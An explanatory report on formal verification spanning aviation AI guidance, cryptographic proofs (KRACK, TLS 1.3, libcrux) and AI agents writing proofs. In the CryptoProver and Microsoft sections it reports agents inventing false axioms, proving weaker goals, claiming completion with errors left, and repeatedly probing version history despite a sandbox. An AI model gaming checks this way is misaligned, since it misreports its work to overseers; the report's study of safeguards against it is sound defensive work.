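The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not finished its guidance either. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August, and EASA still described the issue as a proposal in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators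 in September (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are further off. The agency published its first draft rules, which refer to the draft of ED-324, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet answered the public comments on these rules by September, and that a second proposal has to adapt them to each area of aviation.

Formal methods have a place in this work, but a smaller one than DO-333 gives them in ordinary software. The draft of ED-324 covers their use, a topic discussed in an episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025). The working group's list of planned documents includes reports on reinforcement learning and on use cases, but no supplement on formal methods. EASA has treated proof as one possible way to show that a trained model is robust. In a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace, it studied a network that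 estimates how long a bearing will last. The properties to prove were bounds on outputs, like those in the verification competitions, and included a requirement that small sensor errors change the estimate only slightly.

### What carries over to AI agents

The helicopter's software could be defended because everything depended on a small core. Agent systems can have a small core too, even though their harnesses are large. The code that checks an approval, claims part of a budget and instructs the bank could be a few hundred lines, if nothing else can reach the bank.

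Aviation's use of a fixed interface carries over to AI systems where agents' actions have an exact meaning. Jeannin and colleagues could prove a theorem about any source of advice because there were only 16 advisories, each with a vertical speed. A payment request with a number, a payee and an amount is similarly exact. But if agents use a command line, one command can start any program, so the designer has to choose between flexibility and a useful proof.

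Traceability requires no new mathematics. If every route to the payment function must trace back to a written requirement, a route without one means there is either an error or a gap in the specification. But the tracing stops at the model, as it does at trained networks in aircraft.

The game-based proof depends on the intruder aircraft having a maximum acceleration, which is set by its design and stays the same from year to year. AI agent systems have no comparable limit on what a fraudster may write in an invoice, or on what a planner may do after reading it. Proofs about these systems can do without one only if the system restricts what the planner's output can cause.

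Aviation also changes slowly. The standard for airborne electronic hardware dates from 2000, and EUROCAE expects its first revision in 2028. Agent harnesses, by contrast, can have several releases a week. Symbolic proofs somewhat reduce the work of verifying new versions. The ACAS X formulas leave speeds and delays as variables, so a new version of the table needs a new comparison but no new proof. The comparison took about eight days on ten computers. Engineers can also keep the verified core unchanged while everything around it changes, just as new camera software would not affect the proofs about seL4. They then have to recheck the configuration whenever a release adds a tool or a channel, since either could open a route around the core.

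## The record of verified software in cryptography

Cryptographic software changes more often than aircraft software, and attackers study it closely. Researchers have verified it at two levels. A protocol proof covers the messages participants exchange and what someone who controls the network could learn or forge. A code proof covers the programs that calculate and send those messages. Coordination code needs both kinds of proof, because an executor can pay an unapproved bill if either the approval protocol has a gap or the executor's code departs from the protocol.

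### WPA2 and the key that devices installed twice

WPA2 encrypts the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi access point. When the device joins the network, the two exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a new session key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Others had proved the main encryption method secure. In the handshake's first 14 years, the only attack anyone found was guessing weak passwords.

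The attack that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, known as KRACK, contradicts neither proof, as Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. WPA2 encrypts each packet with a stream of bits calculated from the session key and a packet number, or nonce. The nonce goes back to 0 when the device installs a key and then rises with every packet. The encryption is secure only if no nonce occurs twice with the same key. The attacker gets between the device and the access point, and the following happens:

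1. The access point sends message 3. The device replies with message 4, installs the key and starts sending encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key again, which resets the nonce, so the next packets reuse the earlier bit streams.

Suppose the device encrypts packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the same stream *k*. The attacker sees *c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Then

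- *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂,

so an attacker who can guess the first packet can read the second. The session key is still secret, exactly as the 2005 theorem states. That proof did not model when a device installs the key. In the slides for a 2017 talk, Vanhoef notes that researchers had proved the handshake secure and the encryption secure, but not the combination.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 proof, each of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof omitted the properties of the encryption layer and every counter except one for group keys. It also modeled the handshake as a linear sequence of steps, without the repeated messages that the standard allows.

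Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3, which protected them from the attack on the four-way handshake but not from a related attack on group keys. A device with a refinement proof that it followed the standard would therefore have been vulnerable. A payment executor could have the same flaw. If a message opening a new month's budget resets *S* to 0 and the network delivers it twice, the executor can spend the budget twice.

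In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both their own suggested fix for KRACK and the one that the standards body had adopted. Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed formal model in Tamarin, a tool that looks for attacks by someone who controls the whole network. Without the fixes, the model allowed KRACK. With two of them, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The more important fix forbids a device to reset the nonce of a key already in use. The proof has about 70 intermediate and final statements and took about one person-year.

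The authentication property, called injective agreement, resembles the approval rule. Each handshake that one side completes must correspond to exactly one handshake on the other side, with the same keys and nonces. The proof covers the design of WPA2 but not individual products. Some versions of the Wi-Fi software on Linux and Android, for example, installed an all-zero key when they received a repeated message 3.

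### TLS 1.3 and the case the proofs left out

TLS protects most connections to websites. The working group responsible for it usually patched earlier versions only after researchers published an attack. For version 1.3, which the group began drafting in 2014, it asked researchers to analyse the drafts before release.

*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) modelled a proposed extension that let a server ask a client to prove its identity late in a session, and found that a malicious server, Charlie, could pose as its own client, Alice, to another server, Bob. When Bob asked for proof, Charlie passed the request to Alice and passed her signature back to Bob. This worked because the signature covered a summary of the session's opening messages but not the last ones, and Charlie could make everything it covered identical in both sessions. In response, the next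 draft included the missing messages. Someone had already suggested this change, but the working group had not known that security depended on it.

The same group later modelled a nearly final draft. In *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues covered six of the eight security properties that the specification lists, and published a copy of the specification annotated to show which passages they had modelled, simplified or left out. They also mention that the drafts changed so quickly that an analysis was often out of date within months, a problem that developers of agent harnesses would recognize.

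TLS 1.3 also lets two machines authenticate each other with a secret key they already share. Each machine treats any message that passes a check with this key as coming from the other. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) showed that this assumption fails if a machine can act as both client and server. An attacker sends the machine's own messages back to it. Its server side answers, and its client side accepts the answers as the other machine's because they pass the check.

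Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi had analysed an earlier draft of TLS 1.3 without noticing this attack. Kobeissi explains why in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019). In one of their models, authentication counted as correct whenever the other party held the key, even if that party was the client itself. Another model ruled out the attack by giving each key exactly one client and one server, a restriction the TLS specification did not require.

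Kobeissi argues that the attack matters little in practice, because a client talking to itself would soon receive data that made no sense, and that every analysis had stated which cases it covered. This is reasonable for web browsers but less reassuring for networks in which every machine acts as both client and server. Drucker and Gueron give such networks as a use for shared keys, and groups of agents often work this way. If two agents review each other's payments and share one key, an attacker who sends one agent's request back to it could get that agent to approve its own payment in the other's name. Including the names of sender and recipient in every authenticated message prevents this.

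The working group now has a permanent team that advises it on the formal analysis of changes to TLS 1.3. The slides *TLS FATT* describe how a contact person is assigned to each draft. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), an individual proposal to the same standards body, proposes faster responses and protection against other working groups bypassing the team.

### Nine years of HACL*

HACL* is a library of verified code for encryption, signatures and related calculations. In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues describe proofs of three properties: the code never reads or writes memory it should not, it calculates the same function as a short mathematical specification, and neither the order of its instructions nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets, which gives it protection against timing attacks. The developers write and verify the code in a language called F*,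 then compile it to C.

Mozilla announced in 2017 that it was adding HACL* code to Firefox. Linux also contains some of it, and Python uses it to calculate hashes, according to the notes CPython's developers keep with the code. Those notes also record a memory leak that an update of HACL* fixed. The proof of memory safety would not necessarily rule out a leak, because a memory-safe program can still fail to release memory it no longer needs.

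Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of the library's creators, describes its faults in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He reports that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, accompanied by 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, little more than 1% of the size of the generated code. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for instance in code for processors that store the bytes of a number in a different order. Bhargavan doesn't give the total number of bugs and has an interest in the library's reputation, but the pattern matches what Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems.

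### The dispute over libcrux

Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, develops a newer library, libcrux, which is written in Rust and includes some HACL* code. For recent algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, the developers use a tool, hax, to translate the Rust code into F*, where they prove properties of it. The library is still in pre-release, and only parts of it have proofs.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The table lists six of the reported faults by location.

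| Location | Fault | Why no proof caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform code | A substitute for a special processor instruction gave wrong results | The substitute had no proof |
| Wrapper around HACL* code | Key generation repeated a step | The wrapper had no proof |
| Library that uses the algorithms | A message counter returned to zero | The library's counter had no proof |
| Specification | A formula contained the wrong constant | F* did not check the proof that used it |
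| Proof | A lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | F* did not check the lemma |
| Assumptions about the processor | A description of multiplication was wrong | The proofs took it as an axiom |

The counter fault causes nonces to repeat, the same failure as in KRACK. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter determines the nonce for each message. After 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, the counter returns to 0 without an error. With one common encryption method, the repeated nonces let an attacker forge messages. Cryspen rated the fault as medium severity, while Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, rated it as critical. Few users were likely to encounter it, because a single session sending a thousand messages a second would take about 50 days to reach the limit. No proof of the encryption algorithm could have prevented the fault.

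Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains the wrong constant. The algorithm ML-KEM stores numbers in a compressed form of *d* bits. To recover a number from the stored value *x*, a program has to round 3329*x*/2*ᵈ* to the nearest whole number. It can do so by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder:

- the standard: ⌊(3329*x* + 2*ᵈ*⁻¹) / 2*ᵈ*⌋
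- libcrux's specification: ⌊(3329*x* + 1664) / 2*ᵈ*⌋

1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of *d* that Symbolic Software lists. For the fifth, *d* = 11, they disagree on only 640 of 2,048 inputs, although Symbolic Software states that they disagree on all of them.

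The Rust code used the correct formula, so this error did not affect anyone's messages. An attempt to prove that the code matched the wrong definition would have failed and exposed the mistake, although Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would have shown only that the two matched. The mistake went undetected because the build settings made F* accept the proofs in that part of the library without checking them, while the project's status page listed the part as fully verified. The false lemma went undetected for a similar reason. By default, the build skipped the checks for modules marked as slow, and Symbolic Software found no automatic run that included them.

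Bhargavan published his account on 12 February 2026, a week after the first of these reports. He acknowledges two bugs in unverified code, one of them his own, in code that never ran on his test computers. He explains that the proofs cover only the verified modules, and that users also have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software replied by reporting the wrong constant, the false lemma and another specification error. Symbolic Software (2026) added the wrong description of multiplication on 19 February.

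Whether these findings refute Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. All four are errors in specifications or proofs, and none shows a program with a fully checked proof producing a wrong result. But a user takes "verified" to mean that the proofs have been checked, and for parts of libcrux they had not been. Bhargavan also writes that every change must pass a new verification of all the code. If Symbolic Software's description of the build is right, this verification included modules whose proofs F* accepted without checking.

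The argument about conduct is harder to settle from outside than whether the constant was wrong, which anyone can check with a calculator. Cryspen closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes, blocked his company's account and called the disclosures irresponsible. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of then using the fixes without credit, although a Cryspen advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the bugs. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who found Kobeissi's handling of the matter neither proportionate nor in good faith. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan's concession to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

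Kobeissi has since examined hax itself in *Verification Facade* (2026), which presents five programs that pass ordinary tests and translate to F* without a warning, yet contain a security hole. In some, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust program. In others, the programmer can insert unproved facts that F* treats as true. Kobeissi created these holes deliberately, so they are not evidence of holes in released software. Such holes matter more if the person or AI system that writes the code has a reason to make it look verified.

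### Amazon's library

Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, also combines verified and unverified code. Kobeissi sorts boundary failures into five types and reports that the same types occur in Amazon's library as in Cryspen's. The projects differ in how systematically they document what the proofs cover, whether they run the proofs automatically when the code changes, and how clearly they tell users where the guarantees end. Kobeissi is a party to the dispute with Cryspen, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

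Vulnerabilities still turn up in AWS-LC. In March 2026 Amazon published an advisory for one that Joshua Rogers, an outside researcher, had reported privately. The record in GCVE (2026) links to Amazon's bulletin, a notice for the version that Rust programmers use, and an entry in RustSec, the database that Rust's tools check. Developers who use the library through Rust would therefore get a warning without following Amazon's announcements.

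### Diodon: a small proved core in a large program

Proofs about a protocol and about one module do not cover the rest of the program. Code unrelated to encryption can write a secret key to a log file, which voids the protocol's guarantees. Verifying hundreds of thousands of lines by hand would take too long. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) presents Diodon, a method that avoids having to do so.

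Diodon divides a program into a core, which carries out the protocol, and the application, which is everything else. The proof has three parts:

1. Tamarin proves the security properties of a formal model of the protocol, and engineers prove that the core refines this model. For this they annotate the core's code with conditions that a verification tool checks.
2. An automatic analysis follows secrets through the whole program and shows that no input or output operation in the application depends on them.
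3. Further automatic analyses show that the application uses the core correctly, for example that it never changes the core's data behind its back.

The second part is sufficient because the formal model already includes an attacker who controls the network and can send any message that does not depend on a secret. The protocol proof therefore covers an application that sends such messages. In the researchers' small example, the application may print "message sent", but if a programmer adds a line that prints the whole connection record, the analysis reports an error because the record contains the key.

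The researchers applied Diodon to the AWS Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that many Amazon customers use to manage their servers. They proved that the keys for its encrypted sessions stay secret and that both ends agree on them. Only about 1% of the code needed annotations, and writing them took less than three person-months. The proof depends on the analysis tools being correct and on the program having no data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination.

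In an agent harness, the core would be the payment function and the checks on approvals and the budget. Suppose the bank accepts only payment instructions authenticated with a secret key, and the approver authenticates each approval with a different key. Engineers would prove that each payment the core authenticates corresponds to exactly one approval, and the automatic analysis would show that the code outside the core never sends or logs anything derived from the payment key. If a new release changed only the code outside the core, engineers would have to rerun the automatic analysis but not redo the manual proof.

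The method would need some changes to carry over. Diodon's tools work on Go programs, so a harness in Python or TypeScript would need different tools. If two executors ran at once, someone would have to rule out data races separately. If the key ever entered a prompt, the analysis would have to treat the model's answer as secret too, and would reject every operation that used it. The analysis also cannot check commands that a model writes at run time, because they do not exist when it runs. The harness has to execute those commands where they cannot reach the key, for instance in a separate compartment like the one for the helicopter's camera software.

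### Working practices at the boundary

A project that relies on proofs should publish a description of its verification boundary, generated from the build. In libcrux, the status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, and a comment in the file described a weaker check, but the build settings, which alone determined what F* did, skipped the proof. The annotated TLS specification is a good model for protocols because a reader can look up any passage and see whether the proof covers it. For the payment system, such a document would list every route to the bank and the assumptions about each.

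Proofs also have to run again whenever the code changes. Slow ones can run overnight, as long as somebody sees the result before a release. The automatic run should count the statements that the checker accepts without proof and fail if the number rises. For libcrux, this count would have shown how much of the library still lacked a checked proof, though it would not have caught an error already present in the first specification.

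Tests are still needed for everything outside the boundary, and very simple ones would have found several of these faults. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), code connecting libcrux to a TLS library rejected about 75% of valid signatures of one common type. A test using ten random valid signatures of that type would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the fault. A test of the counter in hpke-rs does not need 4.3 billion messages if it can start the counter just below its limit.

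The expected answers in a test should not come from the code under test, because such a test cannot reveal that the programmers misread the standard. According to Symbolic Software, the expected answers for one of libcrux's signing modes were produced this way. Specifications also need tests. Running libcrux's formula once, on the input 0, and comparing the answer with the standard would have revealed the wrong constant before anyone tried to use the formula in a proof.

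## Benchmarks of proofs and specifications written by AI

Cost used to be the main reason for leaving code unverified. The usual baseline is the original proof of seL4, the kernel on the unmanned helicopter. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying 8,700 lines of C took about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, including nine for tools and libraries. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, that is about $345 per line of C. AI systems now write some proofs for a few dollars per line, but people still have to decide what to prove and check that the proof establishes it.

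### CryptoProver

The messaging app Signal uses curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in Rust. Its original developers reported that three people verified it in five months of focused work. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, gave much of the same task to CryptoProver, a program that runs a coding agent in a loop and checks its work. They kept the code, the specifications of the public functions and a library of trusted facts, but removed the proofs and intermediate specifications that connect them. With Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver rebuilt the missing parts in 11.4 hours for $467 in model fees, and the verifier Verus then accepted the whole library.

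The human proof is public, so the model may have seen it in training, but 108 of the agent's 196 proof functions have no counterpart in it. The researchers also tried chacha20, an encryption library that had no earlier proof. People first wrote a specification from the published standard, and Claude Opus 4.8 then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors.

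The saving is hard to measure exactly because the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing the specifications, dividing up the work and choosing the order of the proofs, while the five months are calendar time. The researchers tuned their system on curve25519-dalek, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar library.

An early version of the system showed why it needed safeguards. The agent had instructions not to invent axioms (statements accepted without proof) or break other parts of the library. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations. An audit found that 11 proofs relied on invented axioms, ten of which were false. One of the false axioms was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five more proofs broke other modules. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45,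 so the invented axioms were not due to a lack of ability.

CryptoProver now enforces such rules in code. It accepts the agent's work only if Verus does and all of these conditions hold:

- the number of unproved placeholders has fallen;
- there are no new axioms;
- the specification under proof is unchanged;
- every other file the agent edited still passes verification;
- the agent has not edited the checking tools or any protected file;
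- the agent has not read old proofs from the version history;
- the agent has not added commands that make Verus accept a claim without proof.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues ran Fable 5 without CryptoProver's loop, search tools or checks. The run took 7.4 hours and cost $1,117. Fable 5 reported the task complete, but the library still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. The sandbox also blocked its 38 attempts to search the version history. These are single runs, so they don't establish average performance. CryptoProver's checks can also catch only the kinds of cheating their designers anticipated.

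### Microsoft's cryptographic library

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of 16,680 lines of Rust. Some of the code comes from SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and the rest is experimental. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, and AI agents prove that the translation matches the published standards. The agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. People don't have to read the proofs, but they must review the main theorems and about 2,800 lines of formal standards and processor assumptions.

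The researchers estimate an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, apparently excluding the engineers' time. Early in the project, verifying one part of the ML-KEM algorithm took about six months. An agent now needs about a week to formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people need a few days for review. Of three models tried on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 completed them all, at about 40% of the cost of Opus 4.8.

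The work exposed several faults. One was in code for the algorithm FrodoKEM, in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. It should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The function combines all the differences into one number *d*, which is 0 only if the lists are equal, and returns the last eight bits of

- ⌊(*d* − 1) / 2⁸⌋.

If *d* is 0, the subtraction wraps around to the largest 32-bit number and the function correctly returns 255. But it also returns 255 if *d* is 65,535, which happens when the lists differ somewhere in every bit position. Very different lists could therefore count as equal, and the program could then return a value that depends on a secret. Dividing by 2¹⁶ gives 0 for every *d* from 1 to 65,535, as intended.

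Another fault was in SymCrypt's code for SHA-3, which can produce its output over several calls. If a call started partway through an eight-byte block, the code could overwrite bytes it had just written. The agent could not complete the proof, so it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The SymCrypt team found the same fault independently by comparing the code's output with that of another implementation.

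The theorems do not rule out leaks through timing, and they rely on Aeneas translating the code correctly. Ho and colleagues also report that models still try to cheat by making false assumptions or proving weaker goals, so people have to review the theorem statements carefully.

### Loops, systems code and concurrency

An earlier report, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), describes a narrower role for AI in the company Runtime Verification's work on code for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm a calculation without repeating it. The researchers wrote six theorems about a function that chooses the smallest of several limits. In February 2026 the AI prover Aleph proved two of them, each stating that the result does not exceed one of the limits. The other four were still unproved in the public repository when the report appeared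 in May.

Aleph and a second prover, Aristotle, did well on case distinctions and simple arithmetic. People still had to find loop invariants, select the right algebraic facts and decide which axioms to accept. The sample was small. Progress since then has been fast, and by September agents in Ho and colleagues' project were writing loop invariants too.

All three projects mainly concern calculations that run in a fixed order, often with a published standard that defines the right answer, whereas coordination code has neither a fixed order nor such a standard. Aeneas does not support concurrency, so it could verify the payment function's arithmetic but not how the function behaves when two executors race. At a few dollars per line, verifying a 300-line payment core might cost about a thousand dollars, but that rate may not apply to concurrent code.

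Khan's proofs about shared data showed that Verus can handle some concurrent programs. Those proofs assumed the lock's behaviour. Sun and colleagues mention another system, KVerus, that generates proofs for real kernel code. They expect their own method to work for other Rust systems but have not tested this.

### Describing real systems in TLA+

In TraceFix, a language model designed new protocols. To check an existing system, a language model has to describe what the code does. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the team behind Specula, reports results from SysMoBench, a benchmark of eleven systems. The benchmark tests whether a TLA+ description has valid syntax, runs in the model checker, matches steps recorded from the real program, and satisfies properties that people have specified.

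Most language models score close to 100% on syntax, but their scores for running in the checker range from 30% to 92%. The leading models average about 46% for matching recorded steps and 41% for satisfying the required properties.

Many of the errors occur because the model describes a textbook algorithm instead of the program. The servers in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, elect a leader. The code keeps only each server's latest vote, but Claude Sonnet's description also kept the old votes. In the description, servers also rejected messages from a later election round, whereas a real server first moves to that round and then handles the message. The description therefore left out states that occur in every election.

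A description that combines separate steps of the code could also hide the race between the two executors, as Raft's TLA+ specification hid the race in HashiCorp's program.

Agents that can read the code and revise their descriptions do much better. One such agent, Specula, gets a perfect score for both recorded steps and properties, but the same team built Specula and the benchmark. In one test, no recorded run used a certain lock operation, so the benchmark could not check descriptions of that operation. The benchmark also supplies the properties, so it doesn't test whether an AI system can decide which ones matter.

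### Translating plain language into formal goals

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate descriptions of tasks, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. GPT-4o translated 24.8% correctly, and Gemma 2 27B translated 34.2% correctly after extra training on the task. These are the two ends of the range that Dantas and colleagues give. A planning program could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but most of these did not match the descriptions. Many errors came from adding object types that the planning domain did not use.

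*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 of the benchmark's problems, with up to three attempts at each. The table shows how often the final translation kept the meaning, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Without an example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 study) | 24.8% | – |
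| Gemma 2 27B, after extra training (2024 study) | 34.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The old range is therefore weak evidence about current models. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports similar results for six models from 2025, which handled 92% to 96% of 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the formal language, but each model still wrote a formula for between two and four of these. In the payment system, "Pay only what the company owes" is also a goal that cannot be expressed, and a formula for it would give false confidence.

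Results are less certain for problems with time and numbers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote versions that passed the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version. Since a different version can still be correct, the true accuracy is between these figures. The automatic checks included a language model's judgement. In a small audit of outputs from the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini, the judge agreed with a person in only 13 of 24 cases.

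These descriptions already state fairly precisely what the user wants. They don't test whether a model would ask if bank fees count towards the budget.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A specification is vacuous if its assumptions can never all be true or its conclusion is true of every program. Suppose a proof of the budget rule assumes both that every payment has an approval and that *Approved* is always empty. No payment can satisfy both assumptions, so the rule follows even for code that never checks the budget. An engineer can rule this out by showing that an ordinary run, such as approving and paying a bill of 30, satisfies all the assumptions. Deliberately breaking the code, as in the test of IronFleet, would also expose the problem. Ho and colleagues ran their formal standards on official test data and also proved facts about them, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

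An agent can also avoid proving something by adding it as an axiom, such as "no executor pays more than the remaining budget". The check for this is to list every axiom the theorem depends on and compare the list with one that people have approved. The comparison must cover the axioms' wording as well as their names. CryptoProver's axiom check compares only names, so Sun and colleagues also locked the files that contain the axioms.

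A weakened property is easier to prove than the intended one, so the agent might replace "*S* ≤ 100 after every payment" with "*S* ≤ 100 after the first payment". People should review the main theorem, keep it where the agent cannot edit it, and have a program compare the text after each run. The comparison must include definitions, because redefining *S* to leave out payments below 50 would weaken the rule without changing its wording. The agent can safely change intermediate statements, since the unchanged main theorem still has to follow from them.

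Dividing work among agents can also produce circular proofs. In one test, Sun and colleagues split a file of 23 lemmas into four groups, which meant an agent could use a lemma from another group before anyone had proved it. The agents proved 11 lemmas, but Verus rejected the combined file because some of the proofs depended on each other. The whole program therefore needs a final check after the agents' proofs are combined.

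### A fault in Lean's proof checker

All these checks depend on the proof checker working correctly. Tests of lean-zip had exposed a fault in Lean's runtime. A more serious fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid, became known in July 2026.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no unproved placeholders. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers as saying they submitted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Openwall (2026) lists the fix in the test version of 29 July.

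The fault affected data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. According to Lean's notice, if such a type also had a parameter that its data never used, the kernel failed to check some expressions. Someone could use this gap to prove "False", from which every other statement follows, including that a program obeys the budget rule when it doesn't.

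Another kernel fault had become known days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. An attacker could exploit the fault only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was vulnerable to the fault Kumar used but not to this one.

An independent checker helps because a different program is unlikely to contain the same mistake. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, did not have the fault in Lean's kernel but had a different one, which someone had independently reported and its developers had only recently fixed. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both faults. Lean's developers therefore advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers, and they plan to support more independent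 ones. Openwall also recommends that organizations using Lean for security recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel.
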